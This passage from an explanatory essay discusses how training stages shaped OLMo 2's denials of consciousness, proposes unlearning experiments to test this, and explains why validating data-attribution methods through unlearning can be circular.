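Assistants normally receive special markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The pretrained model got plain text, so comparing it with the assistant mixes the effect of training with that of the format. Šekrst therefore also tested the later stages without the markers. Without them, the released assistant affirmed such statements 32.4 percent of the time instead of 8.0, about as often as the pretrained model. Its tendency to avoid affirmations was apparently tied to the chat format. This difference in format does not affect the jump in the probability of "feelings", because she measured it on plain text at every stage.

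The study has other limits. The counts for OLMo 2's pretraining come from a similar corpus, not the exact one. The preference data include both chosen and rejected answers, so a phrase's frequency does not show whether training encouraged it. Both models are far smaller than current assistants.

The example dialogues taught OLMo 2 many things at once. The phrases are an obvious possible cause, but learning to talk like an assistant might have changed the completion even without them. Timing and frequency are therefore much stronger evidence that this stage caused the change than that these particular dialogues did.

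#### What unlearning could add

The best next experiment would be to repeat the stage without the dialogues in which the assistant describes itself as an AI. This should be affordable, since the model has only 1 billion weights and the stage uses only 0.65 billion tokens. Researchers could also make one copy of the released assistant unlearn those dialogues and another unlearn dialogues in which the assistant says it lacks access to something. If the first copy stopped denying consciousness across many wordings and the second did not, the denials would seem to depend on what the model had learned about AI assistants, and not merely on a habit of saying "I don't".

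Researchers would need to run the tests with and without the chat markers. Otherwise, a procedure that only disrupted the model's response to the markers could appear to have removed the denials. Even a clear result would not show whether the denials came from the example dialogues or the preference data, since the phrases are common in both. But comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one would show how well unlearning had worked, and several such comparisons would provide the probabilities needed for the likelihood ratio.

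None of this would establish whether the model is conscious. Šekrst argues that its denials are no better evidence than its affirmations, because nobody has shown that either depends on an independently identified state inside the model. If an assistant began to affirm its consciousness after unlearning, this would show only that its learned responses had changed.

### Checks that are not independent

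Several checks provide more evidence than one only if they could fail separately. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.3 and two independent checks each support it with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first raises the probability to 0.56 and the second raises it to 0.79. If the second check uses the same calculation as the first, it will give the same result as the first whether or not the claim is true, so the probability should stay at 0.56.

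Unlearning and data attribution can depend on each other. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced datamodel matching, which uses data attribution to predict the outputs of a retrained model. These predictions then serve as the target for unlearning, which addresses gradient ascent's lack of a natural stopping point.

They first estimate how much each training example $i$ contributes to a certain output. One way is to train many models on random parts of the data and find the contributions $\beta_i$ that best explain how their outputs differ. The predicted output of a model trained on a set $S'$ is the sum

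$$\hat{f}(S') = \sum_{i \in S'} \beta_i$$

Leaving out the forget set $F$ should change the output by $-\sum_{i \in F} \beta_i$. The second step is to fine-tune the original model until its outputs match these predictions.

Datamodel matching is a sensible way to unlearn, but the resulting model can't be used to validate the attribution. Suppose the attribution method estimates that a set of boat pictures raises a classifier's score by 2 points, but retraining without them would lower it by only 0.5. Datamodel matching then trains the classifier until its score has fallen by about 2 points. The measured drop will match the attribution almost perfectly, but it would have matched any other estimate just as well, so the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence for the attribution.

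Georgiev and colleagues avoid this circular reasoning by comparing their unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones. They measure how much the two differ in their confidence in the correct class on forgotten, retained and new images. By this measure, datamodel matching came closer to retraining than the other methods they tested. Contributions estimated from models trained on different parts of the data can also contain real information about retraining, but unlearning adds no evidence that the estimates are correct.

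Using unlearning to check an attribution method can also be circular. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model in two opposite directions and ranks training examples by how much the loss on them changes. Isonuma and Titov likewise based UnTrac on unlearning. If researchers checked either method by applying gradient ascent to the examples it ranked highest, both the ranking and the check would depend on how the finished model responds to small changes in its weights. Retraining a few small models without those examples would be a much better test.
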